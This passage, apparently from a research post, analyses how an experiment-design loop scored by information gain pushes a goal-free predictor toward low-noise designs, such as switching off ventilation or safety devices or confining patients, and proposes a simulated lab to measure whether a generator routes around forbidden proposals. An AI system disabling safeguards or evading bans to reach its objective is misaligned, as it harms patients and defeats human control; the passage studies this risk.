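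The score can also favour experiments that control their surroundings. For the straight line, a reading at $x=2$ gives 0.90 nats when the noise variance is 1. Reducing the noise variance to 0.01 raises this to 3.11 nats, which is more than a reading at $x=10$ would give with the original noise. If the description of an experiment includes its conditions, the generator will favour designs with less noise. Some of these would use better instruments, but others might switch off a ventilation system that disturbs the readings, or keep patients in hospital so that their diets don't vary. These proposals would resemble those of an experimenter seeking control, even though the generator has no such goal.

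I think the predictor could fairly be called non-agentic even though the research loop around it steers the world towards informative states. The predictor's lack of a goal makes deception and resistance much less likely, but it doesn't protect a patient from an extreme dose.

A simulated laboratory could help show how strong this steering is. Researchers could include safety devices that add noise and count how often the generator proposes switching them off, compared with a generator that ignores information gain. They could then forbid those proposals and see whether the generator gets the same result another way, such as by moving the work to a room without the devices.
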